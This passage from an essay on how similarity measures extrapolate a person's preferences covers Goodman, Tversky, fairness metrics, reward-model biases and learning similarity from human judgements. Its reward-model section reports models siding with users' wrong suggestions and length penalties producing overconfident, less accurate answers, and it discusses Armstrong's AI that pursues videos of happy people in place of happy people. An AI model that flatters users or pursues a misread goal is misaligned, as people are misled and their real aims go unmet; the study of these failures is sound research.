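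Logic alone gives no reason to leave out "is either aware or dead", even though it looks like an artificial property. Goodman's best-known example is "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined by then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions give different predictions for the rest. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proves a theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

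*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) proposes weighting properties by their simplicity. It treats each property as a computer program that picks out a set of objects, and gives shorter programs more weight. A temperature-like parameter controls how much more. At very high temperatures, program length stops mattering and all objects become equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem. At low temperatures, similarity depends on the shortest program that can produce one object from the other.

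This breaks the tie without anyone having to say what they value, but it doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation, because the weights are the same for both patients, who need different predictions from the same two judgements. Simplicity is also a poor guide to importance. "She agreed to the operation" and "she did not agree to the operation" are almost the same length, but most people would consider the difference between them enormous.

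### What depends on the purpose

Goodman considered counting only important properties, or adding up their importance, but objected that importance changes with context and interest. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may compare the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot is more concerned with weight and a passenger with destination and ownership, so they may disagree about which bags are alike.

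In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but for someone who is thirsty, the red water is more like the plain water than the acid is.

Goodman's criticism applies to prediction as well. Even when several measurements lie on a straight line, many curves also pass through them. Whatever the next measurement is, it will lie on one of those curves and so resemble the earlier ones in that way. Predicting that the new case will be like the old ones therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies the kind of likeness. The ratings of five and seven hours of sleep had the same problem, since they fit both a line that keeps rising and a curve that comes back down.

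A group can also have no common feature even though any two of its members are similar. Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour is on all three. Suppose someone has judged the red-and-blue and yellow-and-red discs to be good because she likes red. A method that counts shared colours predicts that she will also like the blue-and-yellow disc, which has no red on it, because it shares a colour with each of the other two.

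His most serious objection is that similarity becomes superfluous once we specify the respect in which two things are alike. Saying that two outcomes are similar in awareness adds nothing to saying that the person is aware in both, or in neither. If we know that the patient cares only about awareness, we can predict her preferences from awareness directly and don't need a similarity measure. If we don't know this, the measure has no basis. The argument is strong when a single known feature determines the preference, but weaker when many features matter and we have to combine them.

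### How people judge similarity

Designers could instead ask people how similar two outcomes are. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky found that the answers don't behave like distances. Mathematical distances are the same in both directions, and they obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from *x* to *z* is never longer than going through *y*. Tversky gave 69 students a choice of two phrases, and 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. In a separate test with 21 pairs of countries, students also rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

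Tversky's contrast model explains this by counting features:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ × shared features − α × features of *a* only − β × features of *b* only

The counts can give more weight to prominent features. When people ask how similar *a* is to *b*, they focus on *a*, so *a*'s own features get more weight than *b*'s, and α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share 4 features, North Korea has 1 of its own and China has 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 2.3. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8.

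Tversky questioned the triangle inequality with an example based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

The size of a difference in value is the same in both directions and always obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose the distance from Jamaica to Cuba is 1, the distance from Cuba to Russia is 1, and the distance from Jamaica to Russia is 10. If the Lipschitz condition holds for the two short distances, the values of Jamaica and Russia can differ by at most 2*L*, despite the distance of 10 between them. Someone who judges countries by their politics might want a much larger gap. For that person, the short distance between Jamaica and Cuba is a mistake, because it comes from geography. A measure can't carry value along a chain of comparisons if it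 compares outcomes in different respects at different steps.

Tversky also argued that similarity depends on which other items are present. He asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria:

| Choices | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He explained the change by how people group the countries. When Poland is in the set, people group it with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. If the set includes Norway instead, they group Norway with Sweden, and Austria is left with Hungary.

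A simpler explanation for much of the change is that Norway took votes from Sweden. The two Nordic countries' combined share falls only from 49% to 40%. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this explanation in preregistered replications with larger samples. They found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points when people picked the most similar item. When people ranked all the items, which removes the effect of vote splitting, the combined data gave no indication that the third item changed similarity. This evidence concerns only one kind of context effect, so it doesn't affect the asymmetries or the point that a pilot and a passenger compare luggage differently.

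People's similarity ratings can be predicted fairly well from the features people name, though. Tversky had 40 students list the features of 12 vehicles, and another 48 rate how similar the vehicles were. A formula based on shared and distinctive features, weighted by how many students mentioned them, correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. A similarity measure could therefore plausibly be built from such features. But how often people mention a feature is different from how much they care about it, and the students were not asked what they wanted from a vehicle.

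Tversky concluded that similarity is both a cause and a result of how people classify things, so similarity ratings may already reflect people's values. Someone might call two outcomes alike because she thinks both are disasters. Her rating would be useful evidence about her preferences, but less useful for predicting how she would value an outcome she has never thought about.

### Fixing the respects

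*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) defends similarity against Goodman, accepting that it is flexible but arguing that it changes systematically. People judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the context was pets than when there was no context. Asked why a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult typically says that both hold water and release it later. Beginners in physics group problems by surface features, while experts group them by underlying principles. If we know the context and who is comparing, we can often predict the respects in which that person will compare things.

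They also answer the objection that similarity becomes superfluous. Most similarity judgements combine many properties, and a list of the properties doesn't determine how to combine them. In research on how people sort things into categories, multiplying the effects of matches and mismatches has fitted the evidence better than adding them. Suppose two outcomes match on nine features and differ on one crucial feature. If we measure similarity as the share of features that match, it is 0.9. If we instead multiply a factor for each feature, using 1 for each match and 0.1 for the crucial mismatch, it is 0.1.

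Medin and colleagues add that a similarity judgement is useful partly because it leaves open which shared features matter. A person who sees an unfamiliar snake that resembles a rattlesnake has reason to be careful, even without knowing which shared feature goes with the venom. Something true of one thing may well be true of another if the two are alike in many respects, but very little follows if they are alike in only one.

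This is a good reply to the claim that similarity contributes nothing, and it supports using similarity when a designer knows roughly which features matter but not how they interact. It helps less with choosing the features. The comparison process that Medin and colleagues describe explains which respects people use when they compare things, but their preferences may depend on different ones. An unfamiliar snake is a favourable example because appearance and danger often go together in snakes.

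### Treating similar people similarly

The same condition has had a long trial in research on algorithmic fairness. Dwork and colleagues proposed that a program which makes decisions about people should treat similar individuals similarly, a principle now known as individual fairness. Their rule is

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each decision about person *x*, and *D* is the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a loan that a bank either grants or refuses, two applicants at a distance of 0.1 can have chances of approval that differ by at most 10 percentage points. Within this limit, the bank can choose whatever rule best serves its own interests, and Dwork and colleagues showed how to find that rule efficiently.

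They assumed that someone else would supply *d*. Ideally it would reflect who is truly similar for the task at hand, and otherwise it would be society's best approximation. A regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and the public could debate it. They said that justifying the availability of such a measure was one of the most challenging parts of their approach. The mathematics works equally well with a bad measure, so it can't be used to choose one.

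Later work focused on this gap. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an essentially contested construct, meaning that people reasonably disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) points out that experts find it hard to turn their views about who is similar to whom into a numerical measure. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) warns of circularity unless the measure comes from outside, because someone has to separate good similarities from bad ones.

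In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher develops the circularity objection in more detail, arguing that deciding which features are relevant requires moral judgements about fairness, which must come before any measurement of similarity. A poster on the same argument, *What's fair about individual fairness*, uses university admissions as an example. Whether a difference in race should make two applicants more or less similar depends on what we already think is fair. The poster concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness, but may still be useful for combining fairness judgements that people have already made. Preference extrapolation is in much the same position. A similarity measure can't reveal a person's values without some prior knowledge of them, but it may help apply partial knowledge to many more cases.

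Fleisher also argues that some values may have no common scale. A person may be unable to choose between two careers, and still be unable to choose when one of them offers slightly higher pay. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra pay would have decided the choice. Fleisher concludes that a distance can't represent similarity when such values are relevant to it. For preferences, the problem arises even before a distance is defined, because the Lipschitz condition assumes that every outcome has a utility.

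Researchers have tried several ways around the missing measure:

- *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) uses a standard statistical formula, the Mahalanobis distance, to match prisoners from different racial groups. This distance compares each difference with how much the features vary, and allows for features that go together. The study found significant violations in all four models it tested. But variation in the data is no guide to moral relevance, so someone who rejects the measure can also reject the finding.
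- Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, try to learn the measure from people's judgements about predicting reoffending. They assume that these judgements reflect the measure people hold, so the judgements come first and the measure follows from them.
- *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) asks only that similar groups receive similar treatment. This needs just a small random sample of distances, and works even when nobody could learn the full measure. An AI system that is about to bring about one particular outcome would get little reassurance from a guarantee about groups.
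- *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a fair-minded human arbiter how far people are from a few representative individuals, and estimating the other distances from the answers.

A method that is safe for fairness may be unsafe for preferences. Suppose the arbiter says that one applicant is 0.3 from a representative individual and another is 0.7 away. By the triangle inequality, the two applicants are between 0.4 and 1 apart. A bank that uses 0.4 is cautious, because a smaller distance forces it to treat the applicants more alike. For preferences, a distance that is too small makes the bounds too narrow and can exclude the person's real utility, so the cautious choice is 1, which may leave the bounds too wide to be useful.

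A more basic difference is that a bank can change its decisions until they meet the condition, whereas a person's preferences either meet it or don't. This makes a measure for preferences easier to test. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. The condition on preferences has this property when *L* is fixed, because a single pair of judged cases can refute a measure. If the patient rates permanent unconsciousness at −1, her ratings differ by 2 across a distance of 0.2, where an *L* of 3 allows a difference of only 0.6.

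## When physical or surface similarity misleads about value

Similarity measures that compare physical make-up or wording are especially easy to refute with cases that people have judged. They can rate two outcomes as nearly identical when a person values them very differently, or as unrelated when the person values them equally. They can also give a feature the same effect in every outcome when its effect on value depends on the rest of the outcome.

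### Nearly identical outcomes with very different values

A minute after a patient's heart has stopped for good, her body has the same mass and genes as when she was asleep, almost the same temperature, and most of its atoms in almost the same arrangement. Suppose a measure of physical make-up puts the two states 0.001 apart, while the patient gives sleep a utility of +1 and death −1. The constant *L* must then be at least 2,000, which makes the bounds on most new cases too wide to be useful.

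A physical measure could distinguish the two bodies by comparing processes, such as circulation and brain activity, instead of matter. But it would have to weight these few differences far more heavily than everything the bodies share, and physics alone doesn't determine those weights.

Measures that compare wording have the same weakness, because changing one letter can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models respond to such changes as people do. They rewrote 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, and the new version changes "shame" to "shave".

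In the study, 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models each rated both versions ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The researchers told both the people and the models that strange wording was not an error.

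| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The models would have seemed almost perfect predictors of moral judgement if they had been tested only on the original scenarios.

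Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. I think this is too strong, because the models did respond to some changes in meaning. When a scenario changed from trapping stray cats to trapping rats, people's average rating rose from −2.78 to +1.24, and GPT-4o mini's rose from −3.96 to −1.59. People also disagreed more about many of the reworded scenarios, so some of their averages near zero may reflect mixed opinions or confusion. All four models are old, so we can infer little about current ones from these results. The method is still a good way to test any similarity measure, since it uses cases where a small change in wording should produce a large change in value.

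### Different outcomes with the same value

Suppose someone has promised to repay a friend $100. She could hand over banknotes or make a bank transfer from another country. Handing over the cash moves paper across a room and the transfer changes records in two computers, but both keep the promise, so a person who cares about promises would value them about equally. Physically, though, the cash repayment is much more like bribing an official with the same banknotes than like the transfer.

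Missing a real similarity usually does less damage than accepting a false one. Suppose the only judged case is the cash repayment, with a utility of +1, and a physical measure gives it a similarity of 0.05 to the bank transfer and 0.9 to the bribe. A Gaussian process predicts a utility of 0.05 for the transfer, with a variance of almost 1. The model has learned almost nothing about the transfer, but the high variance shows that someone should ask for a judgment of it. For the bribe, the model wrongly predicts 0.9, and the variance of only 0.19 gives little sign of the error.

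Written descriptions can also hide similarities. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this for the values of language models, which are different from people's preferences. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, trained four open models on 49 of them, one at a time, and measured how each round of training changed the model's choices when other values were at stake. If similarity matters here, training on one value should affect similar values more than dissimilar ones.

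Similarity between the written descriptions of two values correlated at only 0.05 with the measured effects. Comparing examples of behaviour for and against each value worked substantially better, even with the same text-embedding model. The best methods used the models' internal activity while processing such examples, and reached a correlation of 0.45. The ceiling for a symmetric measure was about 0.89, so even these methods left much of the variation in effects unexplained. The results suggest that a designer should compare how values apply in particular situations rather than how they are defined.

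### Features that change direction

A similarity measure can include all the right features and still fail if it treats each one as always having the same effect on value. For example, a more effective trap is worse if it catches stray cats, but many people would think it better if it catches rats. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a general form of this idea, called holism about reasons, which holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another or count against it.

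In Schröder and colleagues' study, people gave an average of +2.60 to a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, but −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. Suppose a person has judged three of the four possible outcomes for a prisoner:

| | Innocent | Guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Goes free | +1 | not judged |
| Stays in prison | −1 | +1 |

Freeing an innocent prisoner raises the utility by 2. A model that adds up a separate effect for each feature adds the same 2 when a guilty prisoner goes free. Since a guilty prisoner staying in prison has a utility of 1, the model predicts 1 + 2 = +3. This is higher than anything the person has judged, although the person would probably rate the outcome −1. A Gaussian process whose kernel adds up a similarity for each feature also predicts +3. If the ratings have no noise, the variance of this prediction is zero, because the additive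 assumption allows no other value.

Multiplying the similarities works better. If each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity by 0.3, the prediction is 0.69 with a variance of 0.83. The sign is still wrong, but the model now gives about a 22% chance that the outcome is bad. The person can also correct this model, whereas the additive model can't represent all four judgements at once.

One reply to holism is that we have chosen the wrong features. If we replace "goes free" and "guilty" with "gets what he deserves", the new feature always counts in favour of an outcome, and a simple additive model works. But to choose that feature, the designer must already know that the person cares about people getting what they deserve. A model of someone who opposes all imprisonment would need a different feature.

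### More happy people or more videos

Even when a system has the right features available, the judged cases may not show which ones matter. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns from videos of happy people. We show it the videos because we want a world with happy people, but it might instead conclude that we want more videos of happy people. That conclusion fits the training better, because every example was a video. A world full of such videos, with nobody left to watch them, would be very similar on the surface to what we showed it.

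Armstrong suggests that the AI would be safer if it considered both readings and pursued both goals. How well this works depends on how the AI trades them off. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to our wanting videos and 30% to our wanting happy people. If the value of each goal rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, the AI maximizes expected value by spending everything on videos. If the value rises with the square root of the resources, so that each extra unit adds less, the best split is about 84% for videos and 16% for people. For an AI with enormous resources, 16% could still make a lot of people happy.

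This works only if the AI thinks of the second reading and can pursue both goals side by side. It can't pursue both for the hospital patient, because keeping her unconscious body alive rules out letting her die, so it would have to ask her.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around the same kind of ambiguity in *Deep Value Benchmark*. In their example, a person keeps choosing doctors who spend time explaining the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has noticed only the specialty might recommend a family doctor who doesn't explain the options.

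The benchmark combines eleven values with 20 surface contrasts, such as formal or informal address. Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and not harming others, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition. Ashkinaze and colleagues generated the contrasts with GPT-4o and chose among them using ratings from crowdworkers, who could reliably tell the contrasts apart from values.

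Each test begins with example choices in which one value always appears with one surface feature. In one case, a user repeatedly chooses an AI legal assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. The test question then swaps the surface features, so that one assistant avoids harm but rarely gives updates, and the other corrects past errors and gives frequent updates. The model must predict which assistant the user would choose.

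Ashkinaze and colleagues made 50 such combinations in each of eight areas, including healthcare and finance, for a total of 400. For each combination, they asked ten questions with 5 examples, ten with 20 and ten with 40, or 12,000 questions in all. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave 104,725 usable answers.

On average, the models chose the option with the user's apparent value 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every model scored below chance, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The number of examples made almost no difference. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and in three of five comparisons they did worse. The rate depended more on which value was involved, and was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare.

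In a follow-up with 1,302 of the questions, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to follow the user's underlying values when these conflicted with shallow preferences. The average rose only to 33%, and the best model reached 44%. Asking the models to reason step by step, without this instruction, lowered the average to 25%. The models' written reasons often mentioned the surface features.

### What the benchmark score measures

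The example choices fit both readings equally well, so a low score does not show that a model has misread the evidence. Suppose the model's similarity measure gives a weight of *a* to a match in value and *b* to a match in surface feature. In the test question, the option with the user's apparent value shares its value with every chosen example and its surface feature with every rejected one. If each example adds the similarity to the chosen option and subtracts the similarity to the rejected option, then after *n* examples the scores are

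option with the value = *n*(*a* − *b*)

option with the surface feature = *n*(*b* − *a*)

The prediction depends only on whether *a* or *b* is larger. Adding examples increases the magnitude of both scores but never changes which is higher, which would explain why the models did no better with 40 examples than with 5. The benchmark therefore measures how a model weights the features before it sees the examples, and these nine models usually gave more weight to the surface feature.

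Whether they were wrong to do so depends on why people make such choices. Someone who has chosen frequent updates forty times may just like them. Also, almost everyone wants an assistant both to avoid harm and to correct its errors, so a strong preference for one over the other would be an unusual reason for choosing. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis found that models relied less often on values they considered more widely held, with the odds falling by about 14% for each extra point on a ten-point scale. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the option with the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

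The follow-up with explicit instructions is stronger evidence of a problem, because the models were told which reading to prefer. When Ashkinaze and colleagues instead told models which value a user preferred, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that models struggle to infer the value from the choices. Another possible explanation is that some surface features in the scenarios looked like values. For example, one option presented frequent updates as a form of transparency that might help prevent problems, so a careful reader could take transparency to be the user's underlying value.

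A comparison with people would help settle this, but the benchmark has no human baseline. People took part only in the validation tasks. They predicted the intended choice 91% of the time when they knew which value the user preferred, and they correctly identified which option combined a given value and surface feature 98% of the time. They did not take the main test, which requires inferring the value from the examples, so we don't know whether they would score above 50%. The newest of the nine models date from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for later ones.

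### Surface biases in reward models

Reward models have a similar problem, because better answers in the choices they learn from may also tend to be longer or more confident. In this case, researchers can often tell which prediction is wrong, because they can change an answer's style without changing whether it is correct.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models can identify the right answer regardless of its style. It rewrites each right and each wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the easy ones, the right answer is more elaborate, so a model that simply favored elaborate answers would still choose correctly. In the hard ones, the wrong answer is more elaborate, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models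 score near chance on these.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark. For the length test, each school mathematics problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a correct answer that a language model had padded out (about 480 words). An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer over the wrong one when both were of normal length, but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to reject a correct answer if it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

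They found other biases as well:

- Uncertainty: adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- Position: moving the correct answer to a different place in a list changed the results by between 2% and 28%.
- Agreement with the user: when a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.
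- Familiar style: rewards had a weak correlation, about 0.1 on average, with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

A benchmark can miss such biases if its own labels follow surface features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that predict the labels without requiring an understanding of the content. In the safety section, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal had the same label, so a reward model could get those answers right by recognising the apology. In another section, nine of the ten strongest predictors were features such as length and formatting. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features significantly predicted the labels, though there may be predictive features that the method can't express.

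### Removing the biases

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If 80% of the preferred answers in a dataset are the longer ones, collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same source will leave the figure at about 80%. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in surface features. Each answer in a tie counts as the winner half the time, so style doesn't help a model predict the winner.

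Moya and colleagues analyze language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In a simplified version where the score is a weighted sum of features, training on a tie between two answers at first changes only the weights on the surface features. The size of this change is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the difference between the scores the model gives the two answers. If the model already scores them equally, *m* is zero and the tie has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest score differences, or those with the largest estimated effect on the model's reliance on surface features. In their experiments, both rules needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce this reliance by about the same amount.

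Someone has to know which features are superficial before they can make a tie. For the hospital patient, the most useful tie would be between permanent unconsciousness and death, but that is the judgement we wanted to predict. Ties can save a lot of work when one surface feature, such as length, recurs across thousands of cases, but we can't use them to discover that a feature is superficial before anyone has judged a case that shows it.

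Fein and colleagues' remedy changes the similarity measure inside a finished reward model. To find the part of the embedding that tracks length, they subtract the average embedding of concise correct answers from that of padded ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. If *p* is this direction, the corrected embedding is *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*, and the similarity between two answers becomes

new similarity = *h* · *h*′ − (*p* · *h*)(*p* · *h*′)

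The last term is the part of the old similarity that came from both answers being long or both being short, as far as *p* captures it.

On RewardBench 2, this correction reduced the correlation between length and reward in the older model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the correction raised their accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar corrections reduced the bias against uncertainty in all five models and the position bias in some of them.

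The method did not work for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Agreement can be good or bad depending on the rest of the case, so it makes sense that removing it everywhere would do harm.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each word-like unit of text, or token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer became shorter, as they intended, but other things changed too:

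| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. It probably had this effect because expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models already favour confident answers.

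Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the model's reliance to another feature. They proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show this in general, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer, because training moves the model towards answers that the test set may not represent. This problem gets worse when an optimiser searches for high scores. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then checking the results for quality and for changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user. These checks can detect shifts only to features that someone thought to measure.

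## Learning the similarity measure from people

A designer can ask people which outcomes they find alike and fit a similarity measure to their answers, instead of deciding in advance which features matter. Researchers have mostly tried this with robot movements, household objects and short descriptions of actions. Early results suggest that people's similarity judgements can help a system learn preferences from less feedback.

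### Asking which two are most alike

Researchers usually show a person three items and ask which two are most alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), who apply this method to robots in *SIRL*, note that people are better at comparing similarities than at rating them numerically.

A neural network turns each item into an embedding, and training adjusts the network until the embeddings agree with the answers. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the squared distance between the embeddings of *x* and *y*. If a person picks *p* and *q* as the most alike and leaves out *r*, training minimises

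loss = max(*d*(*p*, *q*) − *d*(*p*, *r*) + α, 0) + max(*d*(*q*, *p*) − *d*(*q*, *r*) + α, 0)

This is a triplet loss. It reaches zero when *p* and *q* are closer to each other than either is to *r*, by at least the margin α.

Suppose α is 1 and an untrained network places the hospital patient's outcomes on a line, with recovery at 0, permanent unconsciousness at 1 and death at 3. She says that unconsciousness and death are the most alike. The squared distance between them is 4, while the squared distance between unconsciousness and recovery is 1, so the first term is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. The second term is zero because death is already far enough from recovery. Training therefore moves unconsciousness and death closer together. If unconsciousness moves to 2, both terms are zero and her answer has no further effect on training.

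An answer gives the order of the distances but not their sizes, so many embeddings fit the same answers. Fifty items form 19,600 triplets, and people usually answer only a small fraction of them, so the network has to infer the rest from the data that describe each item.

The designer then holds the embedding fixed and trains a preference model on it. The person now sees two items at a time and says which she prefers. A second network learns a score for each item's embedding, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as most reward models.

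The two kinds of question have different purposes. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a robot carries coffee past a laptop. If the mug is full, the owner wants it far from the laptop in case of a spill, but if it holds only an espresso, she may want it close to leave the rest of the table clear. Distance from the laptop matters in both cases. Similarity questions can teach the robot once to take that distance into account, and a few preference questions can then establish whether she wants the mug near or far today.

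### Teaching a robot what matters

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people, so they knew which features mattered. In the harder of two environments, 2,037 numbers described each movement of a robot arm. The simulated person cared about only four things: the arm's height above the table, whether it held its load upright, and its distances from a laptop and from a human.

They compared the resulting embedding with several alternatives. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct movements without any human input. Others learned from the preferences of one, 10 or 50 simulated people, with the same total number of answers. The last was a network with random weights.

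With 1,000 similarity queries, the similarity-trained embedding recovered the four features and predicted new preferences better than all the alternatives in both environments. With only 100 queries, it was no better than random weights in the harder environment. The embeddings trained on preferences were often worse than random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these had learned features that correlated with the training preferences but didn't cause them. The simulation favoured similarity queries, though, because the simulated person always answered using the same four features and every preference was a weighted sum of them.

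Ten people, mostly with technical backgrounds, then took part in a user study with two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each answered 100 similarity queries, followed by 100 preference queries about an assigned scenario. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen meant the robot should stay high above the table. The embedding trained on everyone's similarity answers recovered the two features about twice as well as random weights did. It also predicted preferences significantly better, but the gain was much smaller than in simulation. An embedding trained without a person's own similarity answers worked about as well for that person, so a group could probably share the work of answering.

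Some of the noise came from showing three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, because some participants judged similarity differently from different viewpoints. Others struggled when one pair of movements matched in height and another pair matched in distance from the laptop. Which pair seems more alike depends on how much each feature matters to the person, so similarity answers may already reflect some of the preferences they are supposed to be independent of.

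The researchers also told participants which two features mattered, and acknowledge that this almost "engineered" how participants saw the task. The study therefore shows that people can pass on features someone has pointed out to them, but not whether similarity queries can uncover a feature the designer missed.

### Offering a similar object

In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024), a robot that can't safely fetch what someone asked for offers the most similar object it can fetch safely.

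They compared three measures of similarity on ten kitchen objects. The first used a SIRL embedding trained on a simulated user's answers, the second used text embeddings from the language model BERT, and the third used GPT-4o's answer when asked which object was closest. The user had one of three purposes: sorting the kitchen by colour, microwaving soup or serving wine at a formal dinner. Each purpose was tested with five requested objects, making 15 cases. The SIRL measure put the user's closest match first in 12 cases, and the two language-model measures each did so in 9.

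A difference of three cases could easily be chance, and the comparison gave SIRL an advantage. SIRL received 20 hand-made numbers for each object, covering its colour, material and function, while the other measures had only text. The same simulated user supplied both the training answers and the correct answers. But the language-model measures made some plain mistakes. For example, both matched a red mug with a white mug when the purpose was sorting by colour.

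In a separate test, 20 expert users said which objects they would accept in place of another. The robot's choices agreed with theirs between 70% and 100% of the time with either SIRL or GPT-4o, so the personalised measure had no clear advantage here. These figures also count as agreement every case in which the robot could safely fetch the original object. When the request was a red mug for drinking soup, 35% of users wanted neither of the alternatives. A similarity ranking alone can't show whether the most similar object available is good enough.

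### Triplets from other sources

Answering hundreds of similarity queries is tedious. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead collected triplets while 25 people customised a small home robot. The participants could choose from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, and saw up to 100 options at a time. The training treats the options a person tried as similar to each other, and the options they ignored as similar to each other. In a second study with 42 other people, the resulting features did better on four criteria than features learned without human input. One criterion was how many questions it took to learn a preference.

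The drawback is that people ignore things for different reasons. Someone may skip one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too quiet, and the loss still moves the two closer together. People also tend to try what they expect to like, so the measure partly reflects their preferences.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) trains the embedding on preference labels, then rewards a new behaviour according to its similarity to the set of preferred behaviours. This is efficient for one set of preferences, but nothing in the training ensures that the embedding keeps features that matter only to people with other preferences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead learns a shared representation from the behaviour of robots across many users before it uses any labels, because each user provides only a few noisy ones. This avoids fitting the representation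 to noise, but nothing in the unlabelled data indicates which features people care about.

### Which errors in similarity cost the most

Representational alignment is the extent to which two agents agree about which items are similar. Wynn and colleagues measured it by listing how similar each agent considers every pair of items, then calculating the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that both agents rank the pairs in the same order.

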